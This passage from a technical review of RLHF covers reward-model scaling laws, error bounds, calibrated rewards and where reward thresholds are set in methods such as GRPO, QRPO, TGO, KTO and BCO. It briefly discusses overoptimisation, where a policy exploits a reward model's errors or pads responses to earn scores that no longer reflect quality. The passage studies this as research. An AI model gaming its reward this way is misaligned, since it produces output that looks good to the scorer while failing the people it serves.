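Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data, but they found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a deliberately simple model. The true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A fraction $p$ of the responses are suitable answers to any given prompt, and the policy learns about rewards only through $M$ comparisons. If it stays within $K$ nats of the reference policy, its average true reward can rise by at most

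$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from $K$ applies however much information the policy has. The Gaussian example in the previous section reaches this limit exactly, with a rise of 2 for 2 nats. The limit from $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The policy has no information about any other responses, so it can't do better than choose the best of these.

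Extra data raises this ceiling very slowly. With $p=1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$. In practice, the KL budget should grow with $\log(pM)$, so ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats. Moving the policy beyond this budget gains nothing in the model and risks overoptimisation in practice.

The formula levels off, so it doesn't account for the decline in the 2022 curves. The proof of the matching lower bound suggests why. Its proxy is the average true reward of a response given all the comparisons, so the expected score equals the expected true reward under every policy that relies on the same comparisons. Real reward models only approximate this proxy, and a policy can learn to exploit their errors.

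Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased $M$ by adding prompts, each with 300 pairs of responses. For each proxy, they then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$.

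The slow growth with data is well supported, but the square root is less certain than those figures suggest. A curve in plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and the two shapes are hard to tell apart over this range. The 97% to 99% fit in the abstract covers only the runs with noise-free labels. When the labels were random draws from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed about a third of them, the fit was 94.7% to 96.3%, and $\log M$ fit slightly better for the smallest proxy.

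The experiments also involved no policy training. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N and reweighted the stored responses by the exponential of their scores. Both methods select on the score alone, so they can't produce the padding problem described above, where training changes the mix of responses at a given score. The results are best read as a limit on what selection can achieve with a given amount of data, and a trained policy might start to get worse sooner.

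### A bound on the reward error

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, ask how far a developer's measurement of a policy can be from the truth. The developer samples $m$ responses to each of $n$ prompts, scores them with the learned reward, and subtracts an estimated KL penalty. To keep rare responses from dominating the estimate, the developer clips each log ratio $\ell=\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ to lie between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, giving $\ell^\tau$. Let $\hat J$ be the result and $J^\star$ the value that the true reward and the exact penalty would give. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

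$$|\hat J-J^\star|\le\underbrace{(1+2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nm}}\right)}_{\text{sampling}}+\underbrace{C\sqrt{L}}_{\text{reward shift}}+\underbrace{\beta\,\mathbb{E}\,|\ell-\ell^\tau|}_{\text{clipping}}$$

More data shrinks the sampling term. With $\beta=0.1$, $\tau=10$, $\delta=0.05$ and four responses per prompt, it falls from 0.21 with 1,000 prompts to 0.021 with 100,000. The other terms do not depend on how many responses the developer samples.

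In the reward-shift term, $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution it learned from, and $C$ measures how far the policy has moved away from that distribution:

$$C=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[\left(\frac{D_{\text{policy}}}{D_{\text{train}}}\right)^2\right]}$$

Each $D$ is the probability of a prompt and response together. The term comes from rewriting the average error under the policy as a weighted average over the training distribution, then applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

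In the Gaussian example, if the reward model was trained on the reference policy's responses, $C$ is $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is 1.6 at 0.5 nats, 7.4 at 2 nats and about 3,000 at 8 nats. For a reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.1, on a scale where the scores have standard deviation 1, the bound on the average error is 0.74 at 2 nats. At 8 nats it is about 300, which is too large to guarantee anything. If the errors are Gaussian and independent of quality, the actual average error at 2 nats is only 0.02. The bound is much larger because it also covers reward models whose errors are concentrated in the responses that the policy is moving towards.

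$C$ is at most the product of one factor for prompts and another for responses, which helps distinguish a change in the prompts from a change in the policy. Suppose coding questions make up 10% of the labelled prompts but 40% of the prompts in use. The prompt factor is then $\sqrt{0.4^2/0.1+0.6^2/0.9}\approx1.41$, even if the policy hasn't changed. Labelling more coding questions would reduce it. If the policy has changed, it needs new comparisons on its current responses or, in some methods, an off-policy correction to the reward model.

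The result assumes that the policy can produce only responses that the labelled distribution could have contained, that $C$ and $L$ are finite, that the log ratio has a finite average size, and that both rewards lie between 0 and 1. A developer can't normally calculate $L$, because it compares the learned reward with the true reward, which pairwise labels don't reveal. The formula above covers a policy fixed in advance, and choosing a checkpoint with the same evaluation data makes the sampling term larger. The main text contains no experiments. The bound also concerns the average error over all responses, so underestimates elsewhere could cancel overestimates just above a developer's chosen threshold.

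### A reward that stayed calibrated for 100 steps

Direct measurements need responses whose true quality is known. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) uses mathematics problems with an answer key. Its reward is meant to be a calibrated probability, so about 80% of answers with a reward of 0.8 should be correct. The reward comes from a 26-billion-parameter language model with an added output layer that returns probabilities for the options in a multiple-choice question. Given a problem and a solution, the model judges whether the final answer is correct. The method averages over both orders of the options to reduce position bias, then applies a two-parameter correction. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted the two parameters on 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models and froze them before training began.

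They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, for 100 steps. Each step used eight answers to each of 32 problems, so a run produced 25,600 on-policy samples. They graded every sample against the answer key, which let them compare the reward with the correct grades as the policy changed. In the runs with a learned reward, these grades did not affect training.

The reward's calibration error was 0.074, measured by sorting answers into ten bins by reward and averaging the gap between the mean reward and the share correct in each bin. A comparison judge with the same underlying model, prompt and correction procedure, but using ordinary next-token probabilities instead of the special output layer, had an error of 0.141. Throughout the run, the mean reward was below the share of correct answers by a nearly constant amount, between 0.04 and 0.06. For the comparison judge, it was between 0.09 and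 0.13 below.

The reward stayed calibrated while the policy improved, which is much more interesting than if the policy had learned nothing. The policy's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% from training on the answer key. Training on random rewards gave 72.8%.

A steady gap is encouraging for a fixed threshold, but an average over all scores could hide changes near the threshold. The calibration error pools the whole run, so it can't show such changes either. The meaning of a score did change when the problems were harder. In a separate 50-step run on 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed, the average predicted probability of a correct answer was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. The same frozen correction, which had been slightly cautious before, was clearly overconfident on these problems.

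At a threshold of 0.5, the reward accepted only 65% of the correct answers in that run, along with 9–10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would accept about 110 of the 170 correct ones and 79 of the 830 wrong ones, so only 58% of the accepted answers would be correct. If half of the answers had been correct and the error rates had been the same, that figure would have been 87%. The share of correct answers also changes during training, which would likewise change how likely an accepted answer is to be correct.

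Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because the judge only had to assess whether a final answer was right. A preference reward has to assess qualities such as tone, completeness and tact, where a policy has more ways to look good and developers have no answer key to check against. Accuracy varied even among checkable subjects. Before correction, answers that scored above 0.9 were right 87–94% of the time in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following, but only 74–76% in graduate-level science and code.

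A run of 100 steps gives the policy little time to find new ways of earning reward, and the padding in the earlier example might take much longer to become common. The study used one random seed and one small policy, with a far larger judge built by FuturixAI, the researchers' employer. It shows that a frozen reward can keep nearly the same average relation to correctness through a short, successful run. It is still unknown whether that would hold over thousands of steps of ordinary preference training.

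### Errors that do no harm

Some wrong scores make no difference to the policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient, the family of reinforcement learning methods that most developers use, for a single prompt with exact gradients and a simple softmax policy. If the responses share no features, the logit of a response $y$ (the number that the softmax turns into a probability) changes at the rate

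$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big)$$

where $V$ is the policy's current average reward. Policy gradient raises the logits of responses that score above $V$ and lowers the rest, so $V$ works as a moving boundary, and in this setting it never goes down.

Suppose $V$ is 0.5 and a bad response deserves −1 but scores 0.2. Both values are below $V$, so policy gradient training pushes the response's probability down either way, and the error is benign. The same error could be harmful in a method with a fixed threshold at 0, which would label the response good. A reward model can therefore be safe for policy gradient but unsafe for assigning pseudo-labels, the good or bad labels that a threshold gives to responses nobody has judged.

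Errors on very rare responses are also benign, because the factor $\pi(y)$ makes their influence tiny. But the policy is guaranteed to stay close to the one that the true reward would have produced only if the initial probability of the wrongly scored responses is exponentially small in the length of training. A harmless error on a rare type of response could therefore become serious as training continues.

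An error in the reward can even help training. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all the others had −1. When the mediocre response was much more likely at the start, training with the true rewards concentrated the policy on that response and then stalled. Scoring it −1, a large error, let the policy reach the best response sooner. Shang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once. If one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, giving half credit for meeting only one could make the model learn just the easier one.

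They then tried to improve the usual measure of reward-model quality, the share of comparisons ranked correctly. Their version ignores a mistake if the worse response scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and the new measure usually predicted the results better than plain accuracy did. However, its correlation with the improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so knowing which errors should be harmless in theory is evidently not enough to predict how well a reward model will work.

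Part of the reason is that a reward model also has to give clearly different scores to the responses the policy produces. As shown earlier, the mean reward of the optimal policy rises at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards. Razin and colleagues prove a related result for policy gradient on language models. As the variance falls, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the lower bound on that time ten times larger. This bound doesn't depend on how accurately the reward model ranks responses.

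One test used a copy of the gold reward with its scores squeezed together but their order unchanged. This copy ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. Training on it raised the gold reward more slowly than training on much less accurate reward models, including one that ranked only 66.0% of the policy's own pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.63. For the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy worked better than training on the gold reward itself. After one epoch, the rise in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, though these figures come from only a handful of reward functions.

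Accuracy still matters over a long run. Combining accuracy with variance gave a correlation of 0.94, higher than either alone. When training on a proxy continued long enough, the gold reward levelled off sooner than when the policy was trained on the gold reward itself, and it sometimes fell. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback's stored responses but inaccurate on the policy's own tended to cause this.

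## How does a fixed threshold fail, and where should the boundary lie instead?

In the Gaussian example, the reference policy's scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training at $\beta=0.5$ raises the mean to 2. Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 0.5 before training. At the start, 31% of the policy's responses score above it. At the end, 93% do. For a threshold $t$, the pass rate at the optimum is

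$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu+\sigma^2/\beta-t}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

A filter with such a high pass rate barely raises the average score. Keeping only the responses above 0.5 raises the average from 0 to 1.14 at the start, but only from 2 to 2.14 at the end, and the developer still has to score every response. To keep selecting the top 31%, the developer would have to raise the threshold to 2.5.

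### Other ways to end up in the wrong place

With an implicit reward, nearly all responses can instead fall below a threshold of zero. As shown earlier, only 16% of the reference policy's responses have a positive implicit reward at the optimum for $\beta=0.5$, and only 2.3% do at the optimum for $\beta=0.25$. A developer who used zero to sort stored responses from the reference policy would label almost all of them bad, including most of those that are better than average.

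A fixed threshold can also end up outside the gap between the rewards of good and bad responses. In the earlier DPO example, the implicit rewards of the winner and the loser fell to −1 and −4, both below a threshold at zero. Moving the threshold to −2.5 would separate them again.

Moving the threshold may not help when the same score comes to indicate lower quality. In the padding example, the average quality of responses scoring 2 halved, yet the pass rate could look acceptable throughout. Raising the threshold would help only if better answers still received higher scores.

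A fixed threshold is adequate when the responses and the scorer are both frozen. If a developer scores a stored dataset once with a frozen reward model, no response can cross the threshold later, however much the policy changes. The threshold may still have been badly placed from the start.

### The boundary implied by the objective

The KL-regularised objective implies a boundary of its own. Taking logarithms of the formula for the optimal policy gives

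$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)}{\beta}$$

The left side is positive when the optimal policy gives the response more probability than the reference policy does. A response should therefore become more likely exactly when its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z(x)$. Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models*, call this value the oracle baseline, because a developer would need to know $Z(x)$ to use it.

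For Gaussian scores, the boundary is $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is 1 in the example. This is halfway between the old and new means, where the two bell curves cross. A response with a reward of 1.5 should become 2.7 times as likely as under the reference policy, and one with a reward of 0.5 should become 0.37 times as likely.

This boundary depends on the reward, $\beta$ and the reference policy, but not on the current policy. It therefore stays at 1 for the whole run, even as the share of the policy's responses above it rises from 16% to 84%. So a rising pass rate isn't always a reason to move a threshold. A developer needs a moving threshold to pick out the better half of the current responses, but not to identify which responses should gain probability relative to the reference policy.

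The boundary also describes where a response's probability should end up, not whether the next update should raise or lower it. If training has already made the response with reward 1.5 four times as likely, its probability now needs to fall.

Replacing the reference policy moves the boundary. If the developer takes the improved policy, with mean 2, as the new reference and keeps $\beta=0.5$, the boundary becomes 3 and the optimal mean becomes 4. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) shows that $N$ such rounds have the same final optimum as one round at $\beta/N$. A single round at $\beta=0.25$ would therefore also reach a mean of 4, but with its boundary at 2. A response with a reward of 2.5 would gain probability in that single round, whereas over two rounds it would gain probability in the first and lose some of that gain in the second. Whether a response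 is labelled good or bad thus depends on the reference policy, and the developer should recompute the label when that policy changes.

### Why $Z(x)$ is hard to compute

$Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's responses, which suggests estimating it from samples instead of summing over every possible response. But a few rare responses with extreme scores can dominate the average. Matrenok and colleagues work out the standard error for Gaussian rewards and a large number of samples $n$:

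$$\mathrm{std}\big(\beta\log\hat Z\big)\approx\frac{\beta}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{e^{\sigma^2/\beta^2}-1}$$

At $\beta=0.5$ and $\sigma=1$, estimating the boundary to within 0.1 takes about 1,340 samples per prompt. At $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, a usable estimate takes about $e^{100}$ samples, a number with 44 digits. With 100 samples, the estimate would typically be near 2.1, while the true boundary is 5.

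A developer can't estimate the boundary for one prompt and use it for the rest. Suppose $\beta=0.5$, and the scores have mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 on an easy prompt but mean −1 and standard deviation 1 on a hard one. The boundaries are then 2.25 and 0, so a response with a reward of 1.5 should become less likely on the easy prompt and more likely on the hard one.

### A percentile of all the scores

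Bai and colleagues replace the oracle baseline with a single threshold $\tau$, set at a percentile of all training scores, usually the median. Their method, Threshold-Guided Optimization (TGO), trains image generators on images that each have a score but no paired alternative. Images at or above $\tau$ get a good pseudo-label and the others a bad one. Training then raises the implicit reward of the good images and lowers that of the bad ones. Each image has weight $1+c\,|s-\tau|$, where $s$ is its score. With their usual $c=5$, an image whose score is 0.2 away from the threshold counts twice as much as one at the threshold.

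The "data-driven" threshold stays fixed during training. Bai and colleagues mention that a developer could re-estimate it once per epoch, but their algorithm and offline experiments compute it only once, before the first epoch. The images and scores are frozen too, so the labels can't drift. However, the algorithm has an optional step that replaces the reference policy after each epoch without recomputing the threshold. By the formula above, that replacement should change the boundary.

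A single percentile can be badly wrong even without drift. If half the responses come from the easy prompt above and half from the hard one, the overall median is 1. About 98% of the easy prompt's responses then pass, but only 2% of the hard prompt's do. Compared with the exact boundaries, the median mislabels 40% of all responses, even with unlimited data and perfect scores. Bai and colleagues' bound on labelling errors accounts only for noise in the scores and in the estimated percentile, not for the distance between the percentile and $\beta\log Z(x)$. They acknowledge that thresholds for individual prompts might work better when score distributions differ a lot.

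TGO still outperformed the other methods when Bai and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on human preferences that they had converted to scores. It had the highest average in all 15 comparisons, which covered three sets of prompts and five reward models. On one prompt set, its ImageReward score was 0.760, compared with 0.737 for an image version of KTO and 0.138 for the untrained model. Two other baselines, AlignProp and DSPO, scored exactly the same as the untrained model on two prompt sets, so beating them there is little evidence that TGO is better.

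The choice of percentile could change the score by much more than TGO's narrow lead over KTO. On the same prompts, in a separate set of runs, the ImageReward score was 0.711 with the 30th percentile, 0.751 with the median and 0.517 with the 70th percentile. Bai and colleagues attribute the fall at the 70th percentile to a shortage of good examples. The formula for the ideal boundary, $\beta\log Z$, doesn't account for this shortage, and it gives a value above the median for any symmetric distribution of scores, which might suggest using a higher percentile.

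### Quantile rewards

Matrenok and colleagues change the reward so that they can calculate $Z$ exactly. Their method, QRPO, replaces each reward with its quantile $q$, the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If the original scores are continuous, the quantiles of the reference responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, and so

$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{q/\beta}\,dq=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)$$

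The boundary $\beta\log Z$ is now the same for all prompts. At $\beta=0.1$ it is 0.77, so only the top 23% of reference responses should become more likely. It rises to 0.95 at $\beta=0.01$ and 0.99 at $\beta=0.001$. QRPO trains the implicit reward of each response towards $q-\beta\log Z$, rather than reducing responses to good and bad labels.

In one of the paper's experiments, on a stored preference dataset, the chosen responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. At $\beta=0.1$, the boundary lay between these averages, and training raised the probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones. At $\beta=0.01$ and below, the boundary lay above both averages, and training lowered the probability of both chosen and rejected responses.

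Yet the best results on chat came from $\beta=0.0003$, where almost every training response is below the boundary. Training lowers the probability of the worst responses more than that of the better ones, and the freed probability can go to even better responses. The loss does not control where that probability goes, though, and Matrenok and colleagues saw models trained this way improve quickly and later deteriorate sharply.

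In the main comparison, Llama 8B trained with QRPO on the Magpie-Air dataset had a length-controlled win rate of 50.6% on AlpacaEval 2, against 49.2% with SimPO and 47.7% with DPO. On Mistral 7B, QRPO had almost no advantage over SimPO. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, the average share rose from 20.9% before training to 32.7% with QRPO and 30.2% with DPO.

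Estimating a quantile takes far fewer samples than estimating $Z$. For Magpie-Air, Matrenok and colleagues used one reference response per prompt. The estimated quantile is then 1 if the training response scores at least as high as the reference response, and 0 otherwise.

The quantile becomes less informative once the policy is much better than its reference. In the Gaussian example, a response at the new mean of 2 is better than 97.7% of the reference policy's responses. With 20 reference samples, it would beat all of them 63% of the time and get a quantile of 1, the same as a much better response. Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference policy and resampling, which makes the quantiles informative again but changes what each one means.

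### A threshold for each prompt

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, ask which reward a developer should give a KL-regularised policy to maximise a user's utility when every reward must lie between 0 and a cap $B$. They prove that the best reward is $B$ for responses with utility above a threshold $m^*(x)$ and 0 for those below it. This threshold equals the average utility of the policy optimised against this reward.

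To find $m^*(x)$, they sample ten responses from the base model, which serves as the reference policy. For any trial value $m$, they give responses with utility at or above $m$ a weight of $e^{B/\beta}$ and the others a weight of 1. They raise $m$ if the weighted average utility is above it and lower $m$ if the average is below it. Bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval of possible values, soon finds the $m$ that equals the weighted average. In the Gaussian example with $B=2$, this value is about 1.52.

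This doesn't approximate $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the result is optimal only given the cap. Wang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a base model that gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10%. A user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With $\beta=1$, using these values as rewards raises the neutral share to 23%, while rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%. But keeping the original rewards and cutting $\beta$ to one third would produce the same policy as rewards of 0 and 3. For a given KL budget, no reward can beat the user's true utility with a suitable $\beta$. In the Gaussian example, the threshold policy has an average utility of 1.52 at a KL distance of 1.67 nats, where the ordinary reward could reach about 1.8.

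Wang and colleagues tested a smoothed version of the threshold with two methods that steer a frozen model while it generates text. The smoothed threshold produced the highest average reward in all six comparisons. With Qwen3-8B on the SHP dataset, one of the methods scored 3.40 with the smoothed threshold, 3.30 with the average of the sampled rewards as the threshold, and 3.26 with the original reward. GPT-4 rated responses from the smoothed threshold better than or tied with those from the original reward in 67% of comparisons on average. Because the base model never changed, the experiments don't test how the threshold would behave during training, which the researchers leave to future work.

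### The group mean

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, draws its line through the policy's latest responses. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ responses, scores them, and computes an advantage for each:

$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

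The group mean follows drift without any adjustment. If every reward for a prompt shifts by the same constant, so does the mean, and the advantages don't change. If all the rewards double, $s$ doubles too. As the policy improves, the mean rises, so a response with a reward of 1 is above average at the start of the Gaussian example and below average at the end. The other boundaries stay fixed unless the developer changes the reference policy or recomputes them.

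| Boundary in the Gaussian example | Position at start → end | Policy's responses above it |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta\log Z$ | 1 → 1 | 16% → 84% |
| Median of stored reference scores | 0 → 0 | 50% → 98% |
| Quantile boundary (with $\beta=0.5$ on the quantile scale) | 0.20 → 0.20 | 42% → 96% |
| Bisection threshold with $B=2$ | 1.52 → 1.52 | 6% → 68% |
| Group mean (large group) | 0 → 2 | 50% → 50% |

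The group mean equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ at the optimum if the developer subtracts the KL penalty $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from each reward before averaging. Every response to a prompt then has the same penalised reward, $\beta\log Z(x)$, so the group mean is at the ideal boundary and all advantages are zero.

Advantages can also be zero when the policy still has plenty to learn. If every reward in a group is equal, each one equals the mean, and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls prompts that produce such groups zero-variance prompts. They are common when a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ responses in a group get the same reward is $p^G+(1-p)^G$. With four responses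 per group, that is 12.5% at $p=0.5$ and 66% at $p=0.9$, so fewer groups are informative as the policy improves. *AAPO* (2025) reports that the share of zero advantages grows markedly in the later steps of training.

Differences between prompts make the problem worse. If the policy always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest, its average accuracy is 50% but every group is uninformative. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four answers while training Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In 55% of the groups every answer was wrong, and in another 14.5% every answer was right.

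Advantages also become lopsided in groups with mixed results. If seven of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one has −2.65. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) explains that as accuracy rises, most responses get advantages close to zero while the few remaining failures get very large negative ones.

A learned reward rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, but dividing by the standard deviation can give a meaningless difference as much influence as a large one. Rewards of 2.00 and 2.01 become advantages of −1 and 1, just as rewards of 0 and 4 would. The group mean is also calculated only from the scores, so it can't be used to tell whether they have become less meaningful.

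### Getting a signal from uninformative groups

One remedy is to filter out groups in which the answers are all correct or all wrong. *COPO* (2025) describes how DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does this, but argues that the discarded samples still have some value for training. Another remedy is to compute advantages from something other than the reward. *EP-GRPO* (2026) mentions a method that uses the policy's uncertainty about each token.

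A developer can also add a point of comparison from outside the group. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyses adding artificial responses with a reward of 0 to a group where every answer is correct. Adding one to a group of eight lowers the mean reward from 1 to 8/9 and gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.33. Adding more increases the advantage further, but a larger advantage didn't improve performance.

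The simplest remedy is a fixed threshold. Nie and colleagues gave every correct answer an advantage of 1 and every wrong answer −1, which is equivalent to subtracting a threshold of 0.5 from a reward of 0 or 1 and doubling the result. With groups of four, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 25.5% to 73.8% on average over seven runs, while using the group mean as the threshold gave 28.4%. With groups of eight, the gap was much smaller, with 85.8% for the fixed threshold and 81.7% for the group mean.

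A fixed threshold works here because a correct answer always scores 1, however the policy changes, so 0.5 always separates right answers from wrong ones. With a learned preference score, a fixed threshold isn't guaranteed to keep separating good responses from bad ones as the policy changes.

Nie and colleagues prove that updates from all-wrong groups raise the policy's chance of success on average over many samples, provided that chance isn't zero. Each update lowers the probability of the sampled wrong answers, which frees probability for other responses but doesn't indicate which of them is correct.

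The size of the improvement with groups of four is harder to explain. Subtracting a constant from the reward doesn't change the expected policy gradient, and Nie and colleagues calculate that, at 25% accuracy, the fixed line's expected gradient is only 1.4 times the group mean's. They argue that the improvement comes from getting some signal from every group. However, they used the same learning rate for both methods and didn't compare the fixed line directly with filtering, so it isn't clear how much of the 45-point gap a better-tuned group-mean method could close.

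## How do methods trained on labelled feedback move the boundary?

When people have labelled each response good or bad, training raises the implicit reward of every response labelled good and lowers that of every response labelled bad, wherever the boundary lies. The boundary determines how strongly training acts on each response. A badly placed boundary can make training concentrate on one label and almost ignore the other, but it can't turn a good label into a bad one, as a misplaced boundary can in SSPO.

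### KTO's reference point

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based their method on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people value an outcome $z$ as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point $z_0$:

$$v(z)=\begin{cases}(z-z_0)^a & \text{if } z\ge z_0\\ -\lambda\,(z_0-z)^a & \text{if } z<z_0\end{cases}$$

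In experiments with monetary gambles, the median values were $a=0.88$ and $\lambda=2.25$. With these values, a $100 gain has a value of about 58, and a $100 loss has a value of about −129.

KTO replaces the money with the implicit reward $\hat r$. It also replaces the power curve with a sigmoid, because the exponent made optimisation numerically unstable:

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(\hat r-\beta z_0) & \text{if } y \text{ is labelled good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta z_0-\hat r) & \text{if } y \text{ is labelled bad}\end{cases}$$

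Training maximises the average of $v$. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are both 1 by default, and a developer can raise either one if its label is rare. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15 when there is one good example for every ten bad ones.

The strength of the push on an example is the slope of the sigmoid there. With both weights at 1, it is 0.25 at the boundary, 0.10 at a distance of 2 and 0.007 at a distance of 5. KTO therefore learns mostly from examples near its boundary. This can help when a thumbs-up response has a very low reward because somebody mislabelled it, but it can also make KTO ignore difficult examples that the policy needs to learn from. Drift also weakens the training signal for every example if it moves all the rewards far from the boundary.

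KTO defines $z_0$ as the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, so the boundary $\beta z_0$ is meant to follow the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses. In the Gaussian example at $\beta=0.5$, this boundary ends at an underlying reward of 2, as does GRPO's group mean. A boundary fixed at an implicit reward of zero would end at an underlying reward of 1, which is $\beta\log Z(x)$.

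KTO treats $z_0$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise, training could improve the value of a thumbs-up example by lowering $z_0$ instead of raising the example's own reward. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that stopping the gradient makes training more stable. They also argue that $z_0$ discourages updates that raise the rewards of good and bad responses alike, because such updates also raise the divergence and make no progress. With the gradient stopped, however, the updates don't directly minimise the divergence. A higher $z_0$ only changes how strongly later updates push on each example.

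### Why KTO's boundary can't follow falling rewards

Measuring the divergence properly would require fresh samples from the policy, which are slow to produce. KTO instead reuses the $m$ responses in the current small batch, but pairs each prompt with the response to the next one:

$$\hat z_0=\max\left(0,\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\log\frac{\pi(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\right),\qquad y_{m+1}=y_1$$

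KTO estimates its boundary by scoring answers as replies to other questions in the same batch. In a batch with questions about a recipe, a tax form and a poem, KTO would score the tax answer as a reply to the recipe question. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the matching responses because people often chose them as especially good or bad examples, so the rewards for those responses tend to be unrepresentatively high or low. The mismatched estimate, which they acknowledge is biased, needs an extra forward pass through the model and gives a single boundary for the whole batch.

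Clipping at zero makes sense for an estimate of a KL divergence, which can't be negative. But the average inside the brackets can be negative, because these responses weren't sampled from the policy. If training lowers the probability of most responses in the dataset, as often happens with DPO, the average may fall well below zero while the boundary stays at zero. KTO's boundary can therefore rise with the rewards but can't fall with them below their starting level.

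The boundary hardly moves in some runs. If developers first fine-tune the model on the good responses and use the result as the reference policy, the estimate $\hat z_0$ quickly approaches zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that developers can then set $\hat z_0=0$ to save computation, but that they need the estimate if they skipped this stage or fine-tuned on different data.

In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback for one epoch, with and without $z_0$. Without $z_0$, the boundary stays fixed at zero. Removing it lowered the score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 52.6 to 49.0, and the score on GSM8K from 53.5 to 49.5. Scores on general knowledge and programming fell by only 0.1 and 0.2 points.

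The reference point seems to explain only part of KTO's success in that experiment. Without $z_0$, KTO still scored 9.5 points higher on GSM8K than DPO, which scored 40.0. Removing $z_0$ lowered KTO's score by 4 points, while changing the value function so that it no longer levelled off for examples far below the boundary lowered it by 11.0. The comparison has no error bars. Every GSM8K score in it is a multiple of 0.5, as it would be if the test used only 200 problems, in which case the 4-point drop amounts to eight problems.

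### BCO's midpoint

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, derive a boundary that can go below zero. Their method, BCO, treats the implicit reward as the output of a classifier that separates thumbs-up from thumbs-down responses. With a boundary at $\delta$, the usual loss for such a classifier, binary cross-entropy, is

$$-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\delta)-\log\sigma(\delta-\hat r_l)$$

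for a good response $w$ and a bad response $l$. This is always larger than the DPO loss for the same two responses. To see why, write $a=\hat r_w-\delta$ and $b=\delta-\hat r_l$, so that $a+b$ is the reward gap. Since $-\log\sigma(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$, the classifier's loss is the logarithm of

$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b})=\underbrace{1+e^{-(a+b)}}_{\text{DPO}}+\underbrace{e^{-a}+e^{-b}}_{\text{error term}}$$

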